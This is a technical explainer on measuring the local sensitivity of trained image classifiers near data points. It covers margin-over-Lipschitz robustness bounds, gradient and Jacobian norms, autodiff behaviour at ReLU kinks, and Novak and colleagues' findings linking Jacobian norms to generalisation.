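# Measuring the local sensitivity of trained classifiers near data points

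## What local sensitivity means, and what it says about adversarial perturbations

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. The local sensitivity of a trained classifier is the rate at which its output changes as the input moves away from a particular data point. Researchers measure it mostly because of adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that make the classifier give a different answer. If the output changes slowly everywhere near a photograph, then only a fairly large change to the photograph can alter the answer. The proof is short, but it is hard to check that the output changes slowly everywhere near the photograph, and several simpler measurements are easy to mistake for that check.

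### Classifiers, margins and norms

An input is a list of $d$ numbers, written as a vector $x$. For images these are pixel values, and $d$ is large. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives 784 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 3,072 for CIFAR (small colour photographs) and 150,528 for ImageNet (larger photographs). The classifier turns $x$ into $K$ raw scores $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, called logits, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest logit. Most classifiers then apply softmax, which converts the logits into probabilities but keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class doesn't change.

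Let $x_0$ be the data point of interest and $c$ the class that the classifier predicts there. For a rival class $j$, the margin function is

$$g_j(x) = f_c(x) - f_j(x).$$

The margin function for a rival class $j$ is the logit of the predicted class $c$ minus the logit of $j$, so it is positive where $c$ has the larger logit. Each of the $K-1$ rivals has its own margin function, and the prediction changes as soon as any of them drops below zero. (Later formulas omit the subscript where one rival is enough.) We use the difference because two logits can both change quickly without changing the prediction if they rise and fall together.

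The input gradient $\nabla g(x)$ is the vector of derivatives of $g$ with respect to each of the $d$ input coordinates. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of all $K$ logits, with one row per logit, so the gradient of a margin function is row $c$ minus row $j$. Backpropagation, which also supplies derivatives during training, computes both.

To say how large a perturbation $\delta$ is, one needs a norm. The $p$-norm is

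$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^d |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

and for $p = \infty$ it is the largest single $|\delta_i|$. As Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, point out, perturbations that are small in the $\infty$-norm alter every feature slightly, while the 1-norm favours changes to a few features, in the extreme case to just one. The 2-norm falls in between.

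Gradients need a different norm, the dual norm. This is the $q$-norm with $1/p + 1/q = 1$, so 2 pairs with itself and $\infty$ pairs with 1. The reason is Hölder's inequality,

$$|\langle \nabla g(x), \delta\rangle| \le \|\nabla g(x)\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p .$$

The inner product on the left is the change that a very small $\delta$ makes in $g$. Some direction always attains equality, so the $q$-norm of the gradient is the fastest rate at which $g$ can change per unit of $p$-norm. Using the wrong norm can greatly change the result. If all 784 derivatives in an MNIST-sized gradient equal 0.01, its 2-norm is 0.28 and its 1-norm is 7.84. On a linear function with that gradient, shifting every pixel by up to 0.1 can change the output by as much as 0.784, while a perturbation with a 2-norm of at most 0.1 can change it by only 0.028.

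Many networks in this literature are ReLU networks, whose units output $\max(0, z)$. Such a network is linear within each of many regions of the input space, so its gradient is constant inside a region and can jump at the border between two regions. The ordinary gradient may not exist on the border itself. A randomly chosen point almost never lands on a border, but a proof about ReLU networks still has to account for border points.

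### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The gradient norm $\|\nabla g(x_0)\|_q$ is the slope of the margin function at $x_0$ in its steepest direction. One backward pass through the network computes it. In a ReLU network, the slope is the same throughout the linear region around $x_0$, but one cannot tell from the gradient how far that region extends.

The local Lipschitz constant $L$ is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points of a stated region. Here the region is the ball $B_p(x_0, R)$, the set of all points within $p$-norm distance $R$ of $x_0$:

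$$L = \sup_{x \neq y \,\in\, B_p(x_0,R)} \frac{|g(x) - g(y)|}{\|x-y\|_p}.$$

For a smooth $g$, $L$ equals the largest gradient norm in the ball. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, proved a similar result for functions with kinks, using limits of nearby gradients wherever the gradient does not exist. So $L$ is never smaller than the gradient norm at the centre, and it can be far larger. It is also much harder to compute. Jordan and Dimakis showed, under a standard complexity-theory assumption, that for the 1-norm and the $\infty$-norm no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation even to within a factor that grows almost linearly with the input dimension.

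The minimum adversarial perturbation, $\Delta_{\min}$, is the size of the smallest $\delta$ for which the classifier predicts a different class at $x_0 + \delta$. It is a distance in the input space, whereas the gradient norm and the Lipschitz constant are slopes. It does not depend on the radius $R$. The terminology can be confusing because "margin" is used for both this distance and the gap between scores. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists "input margin" as a name for the distance and "class margin" or "logit margin" as names for the gap.

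Neither a slope nor a margin alone can measure robustness. Multiplying every logit by ten makes all the slopes and the margin $g(x_0)$ ten times larger, but it changes no predictions and leaves $\Delta_{\min}$ the same. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, likewise notes that an ordinary network may have a much larger margin than a Lipschitz-bounded one and yet lose it within a far smaller distance.

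### The margin-over-Lipschitz bound

Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant does give a guarantee. Let $L_j$ be the local Lipschitz constant of $g_j$ over the ball of radius $R$ around $x_0$. Then no perturbation with

$$\|\delta\|_p < \min\Big\{ \min_{j \neq c} \frac{g_j(x_0)}{L_j},\; R \Big\}$$

changes the prediction.

The proof goes as follows. Take any such $\delta$ and any rival $j$. Since $\|\delta\|_p < R$, the point $x_0 + \delta$ lies in the ball, so the definition of $L_j$ applies to the pair $x_0$ and $x_0 + \delta$:

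$$|g_j(x_0+\delta) - g_j(x_0)| \le L_j \|\delta\|_p .$$

It follows that $g_j(x_0+\delta) \ge g_j(x_0) - L_j\|\delta\|_p$, and the right-hand side is positive because $\|\delta\|_p < g_j(x_0)/L_j$. So $c$ still scores higher than $j$, and since $j$ could be any other class, $c$ still has the highest score.

The inner minimum is necessary because the prediction changes when any one rival overtakes $c$, and the first to do so need not be the runner-up. A class with a much lower score can overtake $c$ within a shorter distance if its margin function is steep. The cap at $R$ is necessary because $L_j$ describes the slope only inside the ball, and the slope outside it could take any value.

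Hein and Andriushchenko proved the original version of this bound, for classifiers whose outputs are continuously differentiable. They wrote the change in $g_j$ as an integral of its gradient along the straight line from $x_0$ to $x_0+\delta$, applied Hölder's inequality, and then replaced the average gradient norm along the line with the maximum over the ball. This argument holds for each radius $R$ separately, so their theorem uses whichever radius gives the largest guarantee. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the guarantee equals $\Delta_{\min}$.

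That theorem does not cover ReLU networks because they have kinks, but Weng and colleagues extended the result to them. Like the proof above, their argument starts from Lipschitz continuity, so they only had to show that the steepest slope in the ball still serves as $L$ when $g$ has kinks. A straight line between two points meets only finitely many places where the slope of a ReLU network jumps. Between neighbouring jumps the function is smooth, so the mean value theorem limits the change on each piece to $L$ times the length of the piece. Adding these limits shows that the total change is at most $L$ times the whole distance.

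A Lipschitz constant for the entire input space would also satisfy the proof and remove the need for $R$. Hein and Andriushchenko argued against using one. They describe an ideal robust classifier as nearly constant over large regions with sharp transitions between the classes, so a global constant would reflect only the transitions. In their experiments, the local bounds on the Lipschitz constant were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) states that global constants are usually too loose to be informative, while local constants are tighter but intractable to compute exactly.

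Some authors use a single Lipschitz constant for the whole vector of logits instead of one per rival. The denominator of the formula then needs an extra factor, because the difference between two logits can change faster than the vector as a whole. Luo and colleagues give this factor as $2^{1-1/p}$, which is $\sqrt{2}$ for the 2-norm and 2 for the $\infty$-norm.

### A one-dimensional example

Consider a classifier with a single input number $t$ and a single rival class, whose margin function is

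$$g(t) = 1 - 0.2t - 10\max(0,\, t - 0.8).$$

A small ReLU network can compute this function exactly. With $x_0 = 0$ and $R = 1$, the function equals 1 at $t = 0$, falls with slope $-0.2$ until $t = 0.8$, and then falls with slope $-10.2$. It only increases as $t$ moves left from zero, so the class can change only to the right.

| Figure | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation of the slope at $x_0$ | $1/0.2$ | 5 |
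| Certified lower bound with $R = 1$ | $\min(1/10.2,\; 1)$ | 0.098 |
| Minimum adversarial perturbation | $0.8 + 0.84/10.2$ | 0.882 |

In the last line, the function still has the value $1 - 0.16 = 0.84$ at the corner, and at a slope of 10.2 it falls to zero over a further distance of 0.082.

Extrapolation from the point gives a distance more than five times too large. The slope of 0.2 is correct at $t = 0$ and for most of the way, but no derivative at zero is affected by the corner at 0.8. If the function had started steeply and then flattened out, extrapolation would have given a distance that was too small. The gradient at the point therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on $\Delta_{\min}$.

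The certified lower bound is valid but nine times too small, because it allows for the steepest slope in the ball, 10.2, to continue all the way from $x_0$ to the class boundary. The steep part covers less than a tenth of the actual route, so the average slope along the route is only $1/0.882$, or about 1.13. The gap comes from the step in Hein and Andriushchenko's proof that replaces the average along the line with the maximum over the ball.

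A different radius gives a much better bound here. With $R = 0.8$, the ball stops at the corner, $L$ falls to 0.2, and the bound becomes $\min(5, 0.8) = 0.8$, close to the true 0.882. With $R$ slightly above 0.8, the bound drops back to 0.098. This is why the original theorem maximises over $R$. The best radius is easy to see in one dimension, but with 150,528 pixels nobody can see where the corners are, and $L$ must be computed separately for every candidate radius.

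### Bounds and estimates of bounds

An attack is an optimisation procedure that searches for a small perturbation that changes the prediction. A single success gives an upper bound on $\Delta_{\min}$, namely the size of the perturbation found. In the example above, $g(0.9) = -0.18$, so $t = 0.9$ is a successful attack and $\Delta_{\min} \le 0.9$. A failed attack does not establish a lower bound, because a better search might have succeeded. A guarantee of security needs a certified lower bound, which requires a proof that no perturbation below a given size changes the prediction.

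The margin-over-Lipschitz proof holds when $L$ is exact or overestimated, since a larger $L$ only shrinks the result, but it fails when $L$ is underestimated. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) therefore requires an upper bound on sensitivity. Its method computes a constant for each rival's margin function from the spectral norms of the network's weight matrices. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

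Suppose someone estimates $L$ in the one-dimensional example by checking the slope at a handful of points between $-1$ and 1, all of which happen to lie to the left of 0.8. The estimate is 0.2, and the formula returns $\min(5, 1) = 1$. That figure is wrong, because the perturbation of 0.9 already changes the class, but the error can't be detected from the calculation alone.

Not every underestimate of $L$ makes the result false. An estimate of 5, less than half the true value, would give 0.2, which is still below 0.882. The result becomes false only once the estimate drops below about 1.13. So if $L$ is too small, the robustness figure may be too large, and we can't tell whether it is without knowing $\Delta_{\min}$, the quantity the calculation was meant to tell us about.

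In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." He was criticizing CLEVER, the score that Weng and colleagues compute by dividing the margin by a statistical estimate of $L$. His counterexamples relied on gradient masking, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes as a lack of useful gradients for generating adversarial examples. But the problem does not depend on masking. A true lower bound can never exceed the size of a successful attack, yet when Weng and colleagues compared their estimates with 2-norm attacks aimed at the least likely class on Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the estimated lower bound was larger than the perturbation the attack had found for 25% of the images. They described the differences as fairly small.

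## Gradient and Jacobian norms at a single point

The measurements of local sensitivity that require the least computation use only derivatives at the data point $x_0$. One of them, the "Jacobian norm", has several definitions. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) uses the Jacobian of the logits, while *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) uses the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities. The two norms can differ by a factor of thousands for the same network at the same point.

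### Backward and forward passes

Let $J$ be the Jacobian at $x_0$, a $K \times d$ matrix. Automatic differentiation, which neural-network software uses to compute derivatives, applies the chain rule one operation at a time and can multiply by $J$ or $J^\top$ without computing the whole matrix. A backward pass takes a list $u$ of $K$ weights, one per logit, and returns $J^\top u$, the gradient of the weighted sum of the logits. A forward-mode pass takes a direction $v$ in the input space and returns $Jv$, the rate at which each logit changes as the input moves along $v$.

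Computing the gradient of a margin function takes one backward pass. Weighting the predicted class's logit by 1, the rival's by $-1$ and all others by 0 gives $\nabla g_j(x_0)$, from which one computes the $q$-norm. To cover every rival, one runs a pass for each logit and subtracts each rival's row of the Jacobian from the predicted class's row. This takes ten passes for MNIST or CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

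### The Frobenius norm

The Frobenius norm treats the Jacobian as one long list of numbers and takes its 2-norm:

$$\|J\|_F^2 = \sum_{k=1}^K \sum_{i=1}^d J_{ki}^2 .$$

Computing it exactly takes $K$ backward passes. Hoffman and colleagues wanted to penalise the norm during training, where a cost that grows with the number of classes is prohibitive, so they estimated it from random projections. They draw a vector $u$ uniformly from the unit sphere in $K$ dimensions and run one backward pass to get $J^\top u$. By symmetry, each coordinate of $u$ has a mean square of $1/K$, and the product of two different coordinates averages to zero. Therefore

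$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J^\top u\|_2^2 = \sum_{k,l} \mathbb{E}[u_k u_l]\,(JJ^\top)_{kl} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (JJ^\top)_{kk} = \frac{1}{K}\|J\|_F^2 ,$$

and multiplying the result by $K$ gives an estimate that is right on average. (Their printed formula for averaging several projections leaves out the factor $K$, but their algorithm includes it.) The factor disappears if the coordinates of $u$ are independent with variance 1, as in the version that Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, use. *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* (2026) recommends random signs because they minimise the variance.

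A single projection gives a poor estimate at one point. Hoffman and colleagues proved that the variance of the estimate, relative to the square of its mean, is at most $2(K-1)/(K+2)$, where $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes this bound is 1.5, so the standard deviation can exceed the quantity being estimated. Reducing the standard deviation to 10% of that quantity could take 150 projections, whereas ten backward passes give the exact answer. With 1,000 classes, about 200 projections achieve the same precision, compared with 1,000 backward passes for the exact answer. The noise matters less in training because it averages out over a batch of images. With batches of 100, Hoffman and colleagues found that a single projection gave nearly the same accuracy and the same Jacobian norm as the exact penalty, and training on MNIST took about 1.3 times the usual computation.

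What the Frobenius norm measures is the response to random noise. Let each coordinate of $\delta$ be an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ is small, the logits change by approximately $J\delta$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\delta\|_2^2 = \sum_k \sum_{i,i'} J_{ki}J_{ki'}\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_i\delta_{i'}] = \sigma^2 \|J\|_F^2 ,$$

because $\mathbb{E}[\delta_i\delta_{i'}]$ equals $\sigma^2$ when $i = i'$ and zero otherwise. Novak and colleagues gave this derivation for probabilities, and it works the same way for logits.

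One can estimate the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian without derivatives by adding noise to the input and running the network forwards. Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020) use such a noise-based measure in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*. On four convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, it took 0.085 seconds on average, compared with 1.165 seconds for the Jacobian. Their statistic isn't quite the Frobenius norm, however, because it averages the change over all the logits before taking the variance. A rise of 3 in one logit therefore cancels a fall of 3 in another, although together they change the margin between those two classes by 6.

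### The spectral norm

The spectral norm of $J$ is the largest value of $\|J\delta\|_2$ over all $\delta$ of length 1. To see which perturbation attains it, decompose $J$ into singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$. Each $s_r$ comes with an input direction $v_r$ that $J$ stretches by the factor $s_r$; the input directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions to which $J$ sends them. If $a_r$ is the component of $\delta$ along $v_r$, then

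$$\|J\delta\|_2^2 = \sum_r s_r^2 a_r^2 \le s_1^2 \sum_r a_r^2 \le s_1^2 \|\delta\|_2^2 ,$$

with equality when $\delta$ points along $v_1$. So $s_1$ is the spectral norm, and a small perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can move the vector of logits by at most about $\varepsilon s_1$.

The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of all the $s_r^2$, so it lies between $s_1^2$ and $K s_1^2$. Walker and colleagues call its ratio to the squared spectral norm, $s_1^2$, the effective rank. With ten classes, the Frobenius norm is at most 3.2 times the spectral norm, and the two are equal if all the rows of $J$ are multiples of one vector. Novak and colleagues call the Frobenius norm "average-case sensitivity", which is a little misleading because the norm is never below the worst-case slope at the point. The noise typically has length $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so the average response per unit of length is only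 $\|J\|_F/\sqrt{d}$.

Power iteration finds the spectral norm without building the matrix. *Generalizing and Improving Jacobian and Hessian Regularization* (2022) writes out the recurrence:

1. Start with a random unit vector $v$ in the input space.
2. Compute $Jv$ with a forward-mode pass, then $J^\top(Jv)$ with a backward pass.
3. Rescale the result to length 1, call it $v$, and go back to step 2.

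Each round multiplies the component of $v$ along $v_r$ by $s_r^2$ before rescaling, so the component with the largest singular value eventually dominates and $\|Jv\|_2$ approaches $s_1$. Convergence is slower when $s_2$ is closer to $s_1$. If $s_2 = 0.9\,s_1$, the ratio of the second component to the first shrinks by a factor of 0.81 per round, to 12% of its initial value after ten rounds. Since $v$ has length 1, $\|Jv\|_2$ cannot exceed $s_1$, so stopping early underestimates $s_1$.

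Forward mode is less common in software than the backward pass, but *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) points out that backward passes can replace it. Because $J^\top u$ is linear in $u$, differentiating the inner product of $J^\top u$ and $v$ with respect to $u$ gives $Jv$. For ReLU networks, *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* (2022) instead records which units are active at the input. This determines the network's linear map in the surrounding region, and vectors are then sent forwards and backwards through that map.

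Power iteration is unnecessary for a classifier with few classes. Ten backward passes give the whole Jacobian of a CIFAR-10 network, and the largest eigenvalue of the $10 \times 10$ matrix $JJ^\top$ is $s_1^2$. Power iteration becomes worthwhile when there are many outputs. *Model-Aware Regularization For Learning Approaches To Inverse Problems* (2020) found that the Jacobians of ten samples filled 16 GB of memory for a convolutional network. A single ImageNet Jacobian, with 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, takes about 0.6 GB at 32-bit precision.

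Both norms measure perturbations and outputs in the 2-norm. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (Tsyganov, Frolov et al., 2025) estimates two alternatives using only matrix-vector products. The two-to-infinity norm is the length of the longest row of $J$, which is the steepest slope of any single logit. The one-to-two norm is the length of the longest column, which is the largest effect of any single input coordinate on the logit vector.

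A Jacobian norm also limits how steep the margin functions can be. Each $g_j$ combines two logits with weights 1 and $-1$, which form a vector of length $\sqrt{2}$, so $\|\nabla g_j\|_2 \le \sqrt{2}\,s_1$. However, $J$ can be large while every margin function is flat, if the logits rise and fall together. Margin gradients are therefore the better measurement for questions about adversarial perturbations, and with few classes they take no more computation.

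### Random directions and the gradient direction

How far apart are the typical and the worst perturbation? A linear margin function $g(x) = \langle w, x\rangle + b$ gives an exact answer. A step of length $\varepsilon$ straight against the gradient lowers $g$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, and no other step of that length lowers it more. Now take a step of the same length in a random direction $u$, drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. The squares of the coordinates of $u$ add up to 1 and all have the same mean, which must be $1/d$. Products of different coordinates again average to zero, so

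$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle w,u\rangle^2 = \sum_i w_i^2\,\mathbb{E}[u_i^2] = \frac{\|w\|_2^2}{d}.$$

The root-mean-square change is $\varepsilon\|w\|_2/\sqrt{d}$, smaller than the worst case by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. The factor is 28 for MNIST, about 55 for CIFAR-10 ($d = 3{,}072$) and about 388 for ImageNet images with 150,528 values.

Trying more random directions hardly helps. The change is close to normally distributed across directions, so on CIFAR-10 a direction with even a tenth of the gradient direction's effect lies 5.5 standard deviations from the mean. Fewer than one random direction in ten million has that much effect. If a step of length 0.5 along the gradient just reaches the class boundary, a random step that lowers the margin at the typical rate would need a length of about 28, half the diagonal of the cube of possible CIFAR-10 images with pixel values between 0 and 1. A classifier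 can therefore tolerate clearly visible random noise and still fail under a perturbation too small to notice.

Hoffman and colleagues enlarged perturbations of 1,000 test images until the prediction changed, and compared the lengths required. They tested one MNIST network and two CIFAR-10 networks, with and without defences. White noise required the largest perturbations, followed by the fast gradient sign method, which uses one gradient taken at the clean image, and then projected gradient descent, which repeats such steps. The Carlini–Wagner attack, a more thorough optimisation, required the smallest. White noise therefore has to be larger than gradient-based perturbations in these nonlinear networks, as in the linear case, but the comparison doesn't test the factor of 55, which holds only where the margin function is linear.

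### Derivatives of logits and derivatives of probabilities

Softmax turns the logits into probabilities $p_k = e^{f_k}/\sum_l e^{f_l}$. Differentiating the probability of the predicted class gives

$$\nabla p_c = p_c \sum_{j \ne c} p_j\, \nabla g_j .$$

The gradient of the probability, $\nabla p_c$, is a weighted sum of the margin gradients, and the weight on each rival class has that class's probability as a factor. When the classifier is confident, these probabilities are all close to zero, so $\nabla p_c$ is tiny even when the margin functions are steep.

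With two classes the formula reduces to $\nabla p_c = p_c(1-p_c)\nabla g$, which makes the effect of a change of scale easy to follow. If a linear margin function has $g(x_0) = 2$ and a gradient of length 1, the class boundary is exactly 2 away from $x_0$. Multiplying both logits by 5 does not move the boundary.

| Quantity at $x_0$ | Original logits | Logits × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin $g$ | 2 | 10 |
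| Length of the logit-margin gradient | 1 | 5 |
| Probability of the predicted class | 0.881 | 0.99995 |
| Length of the probability gradient | 0.105 | 0.00023 |
| Logit margin ÷ its gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gap between the probabilities ÷ its gradient | 3.6 | 2,203 |
| True distance to the boundary | 2 | 2 |

Someone who looked only at logit gradients would conclude that the scaled classifier is five times as sensitive. Someone who looked only at probability gradients would conclude that it is about 460 times less sensitive. Neither is right about the distance to the boundary. The small probability gradient is also very local: at the boundary itself, where $p_c = 1/2$, the same scaling makes the probability five times steeper. The probability curve has become a cliff with a plateau on each side, and $x_0$ stands on the plateau. (At still larger margins, rounding makes the computed gradient exactly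 zero.)

Confidence has this effect whether or not the prediction is correct. Novak and colleagues showed that if the gradients of the logits have similar lengths, the gradient of the true class's probability $p_y$ is roughly proportional to $p_y(1-p_y)$, which approaches zero as $p_y$ approaches 0 or 1. In their experiments, some misclassified points had Jacobian norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified points. Forouzesh and colleagues objected to the probability Jacobian for this reason. Novak and colleagues had preferred it because it predicted test performance better than the logit Jacobian did in their experiments, but predicting test performance is a different purpose from measuring the distance to a boundary.

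A drop in the logit Jacobian norm also doesn't by itself show that margins have grown, because a network can lower the norm by shrinking all its logits, which moves no decision boundary. Hoffman and colleagues trained MNIST networks with and without a penalty on this Jacobian. The penalty cut the average Frobenius norm from 32.9 to 1.1 while test accuracy stayed at about 99%, and they read the drop as a sign of larger margins around each prediction. The better evidence for this is that the penalised networks held up better in their noise and attack tests.

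### From a slope to an estimated distance

Dividing the margin by the gradient norm removes the problem of scale, because any factor that multiplies all the logits cancels. The quotient also scales correctly with the input units. Recoding pixels from 0–1 to 0–255 divides every derivative by 255, so the quotient becomes 255 times larger, as a distance in the new units should.

The quotient is a distance because it solves a linear approximation of the problem. Near $x_0$,

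$$g_j(x_0+\delta) \approx g_j(x_0) + \langle \nabla g_j(x_0), \delta\rangle .$$

By Hölder's inequality, the inner product can fall no lower than $-\|\nabla g_j(x_0)\|_q\|\delta\|_p$, and some direction attains this value. So the smallest $\delta$ that brings the right-hand side to zero has $p$-norm $g_j(x_0)/\|\nabla g_j(x_0)\|_q$, and the first-order estimate of the minimum adversarial perturbation is

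$$\hat\Delta = \min_{j \ne c} \frac{g_j(x_0)}{\|\nabla g_j(x_0)\|_q} .$$

The estimate $\hat\Delta$ has the form of the margin-over-Lipschitz bound, but it uses the slope at the centre of the ball instead of the steepest slope inside it. The steepest slope is at least as large as the slope at the centre, so $\hat\Delta$ is at least as large as the certified lower bound. It may also exceed $\Delta_{\min}$, as the extrapolated distance did in the one-dimensional example.

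In a ReLU network, the approximation is exact throughout the linear region around $x_0$. If the point where the approximation reaches zero lies in that region, it is on a class boundary, and $\Delta_{\min}$ is at most $\hat\Delta$. To guarantee equality, the whole ball of radius $\hat\Delta$ must fit inside the region; otherwise a steeper slope in a neighboring region could bring the boundary closer in another direction. One forward pass is enough to check the first condition, by comparing which units are active at the two points. The second is much harder to check in thousands of dimensions.

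Novak and colleagues roughly measure how soon the slope changes. They give each unit a code for the linear piece it is on, move along a closed path through shifted copies of the image, and count how often the codes change. Unlike the gradient at a single point, this count reflects changes in the slope, but only along that path.

Walker and colleagues define a classifier's local robustness at a data point as $\hat\Delta$, the 2-norm distance from the point to the decision boundary of the classifier's linear approximation there. They prove that, under a constraint that rules out flat classifiers, $\hat\Delta$ is as large as possible when every row of the Jacobian is a multiple of the data point. Because the theorem concerns the linear approximation, it gives no lower bound on the actual distance $\Delta_{\min}$ for a network that is nonlinear between the point and the boundary.

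### What software returns at a kink

The ordinary derivative may not exist at a border between linear regions, but automatic differentiation still returns a number there. PyTorch sets the derivative of $\max(0,z)$ at $z = 0$ to 0 and then applies the chain rule. In the one-dimensional example, $g(t) = 1 - 0.2t - 10\max(0,\,t-0.8)$, this gives a derivative of $-0.2$ at the corner $t = 0.8$. This is the slope to the left of the corner, but the slope to the right is $-10.2$.

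*Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (2025) notes that such points require a generalised derivative. The usual choice is the Clarke generalised Jacobian, which consists of all the limits of Jacobians at nearby smooth points and all weighted averages of those limits. At the corner in the example, it is the whole interval from $-10.2$ to $-0.2$. The software returns $-0.2$, the gentlest slope in this interval.

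Sometimes the answer doesn't even belong to the set. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as

$$I(x) = 2x - \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x).$$

Let $f(x) = 2x - \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$. Since $\max(0,x) - \max(0,-x) = x$, the function simplifies to $f(x) = x$, and its slope is 1 everywhere. But at $x = 0$ PyTorch assigns a derivative of 0 to both $\max$ terms and returns 2. Setting the derivative of $\max(0,z)$ at zero to 1 instead would give $2 - 1 - 1 = 0$, which is also wrong. Both errors occur because PyTorch applies the chain rule to each $\max$ term separately, which doesn't account for the kinks in the two terms canceling.

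Jordan and Dimakis proved that this cannot happen in a network "in general position", meaning that the inputs where any $m$ units are simultaneously at their kinks form pieces of dimension $d - m$. In one dimension, two units can therefore never have a kink at the same point, so the identity example violates the condition at zero. For networks in general position, the chain rule always returns a member of the generalised Jacobian, provided that the software uses a value between 0 and 1 for the derivative of $\max(0,z)$ at zero. Networks that violate the condition have measure zero in the space of all possible weights, so a network with randomly perturbed weights is almost surely in general position.

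Deliberate design choices can still produce exceptions. The "almost every network" result doesn't cover networks without bias terms, such as the ones Novak and colleagues trained, because these networks form a set of measure zero. Data points can also lie exactly on kinks. If a convolutional layer has no biases and the software codes black as 0, every unit applied to an all-black patch has a pre-activation of exactly 0. PyTorch then returns a zero derivative through those units, even though brightening the patch could activate some of them.

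## What Jacobian norms around test points have been found to predict

Novak and colleagues measured Jacobian norms to test whether sensitivity near the data predicts generalisation better than parameter count does. Generalisation is how well a network performs on data outside its training set. Parameter count is a poor guide to it because networks with very many parameters can fit almost any training set, even one with random labels, yet often generalise better than small networks. Among the CIFAR-10 networks in this study, the best generaliser had around 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest network that could fit the training data.

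### Jacobian norms and the generalisation gap

Their measure is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities, averaged over the test images, and it needs no labels. They compared it with the generalisation gap, which is a network's training accuracy minus its test accuracy.

For the main experiment they trained 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), with the images cropped to 24 × 24 pixels. They chose the settings at random, including widths from 1 to 65,536 units, depths from 2 to 65 layers, five activation functions and five optimisers. The comparison on CIFAR-10 covers 2,160 networks, all with 100% training accuracy. This restriction makes the gap equal to the test error and prevents networks that failed to train from distorting the result.

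Networks with a lower mean Jacobian norm tended to have a smaller generalization gap on all four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Novak and colleagues show this relationship in scatter plots but give no correlation coefficients, so its strength can't be compared with the figures in later studies.

Their second measure, which counts how often units switch between linear pieces near a test image, did worse. It did not generally correlate with the gap across the 2,160 CIFAR-10 networks and 2,097 CIFAR-100 networks. They attribute this to network size, since a network with more units has more that can switch, whatever function it computes.

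### Networks that differ in one setting

A correlation across thousands of varied networks could come from some other property that varies with the norm. Novak and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of networks that share every setting except one. They looked at four changes known to affect generalisation:

- training on the true labels or on random ones;
- training with or without data augmentation, here random shifts and flips of the images;
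- using ReLU units or HardSigmoid units, whose output stays between 0 and 1;
- training on small batches or on the whole training set at once.

In each case, the setting with the smaller generalisation gap also had the lower Jacobian norm. It also had the lower switch count, except in the comparison between small-batch and full-batch training. The switch count tracks the generalisation gap better in these comparisons than across the whole collection because the two networks in a pair have the same number of units.

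Few networks trained with augmentation reached 100% training accuracy, so their smaller generalisation gap might have come from lower training accuracy alone, but Novak and colleagues confirmed that their test accuracy was also higher. The full-batch networks were trained with a different optimiser, L-BFGS, so the fourth comparison doesn't isolate batch size. Even a comparison that changed only one setting wouldn't show whether low sensitivity improves generalisation or whether the change of setting produces both.

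### Sensitivity near the training data and away from it

The result depends on measuring near real images. Novak and colleagues picked three MNIST training images, drew the ellipse through them in the 784-dimensional input space, and measured the Jacobian norm at about a million points along it, averaging over 128 training runs of a 20-layer ReLU network. The norm dropped sharply near each image and rose between them, and it rose further when the three digits belonged to different classes. Along a randomly placed ellipse far from any real digit, the norm stayed roughly constant.

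Part of the drop may come from softmax. A network with perfect training accuracy is usually very confident at its training images, and confidence alone shrinks the derivatives of the probabilities. But the switch count, which doesn't involve softmax, also fell near the training images, so the network's function has fewer kinks there.

This result suggests that a derivative taken at a data point describes the function where it changes unusually slowly. But the ellipses extend much further from the images than adversarial perturbations do, so they don't show whether the slope rises within the short distance an attacker would use.

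### Individual test images

Novak and colleagues plotted the Jacobian norm at 1,000 test images against the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the true class. Most of the images with the highest norms were misclassified, but so were some images with extremely small norms, as mentioned earlier. Networks trained with a squared-error loss showed a similar but noisier pattern.

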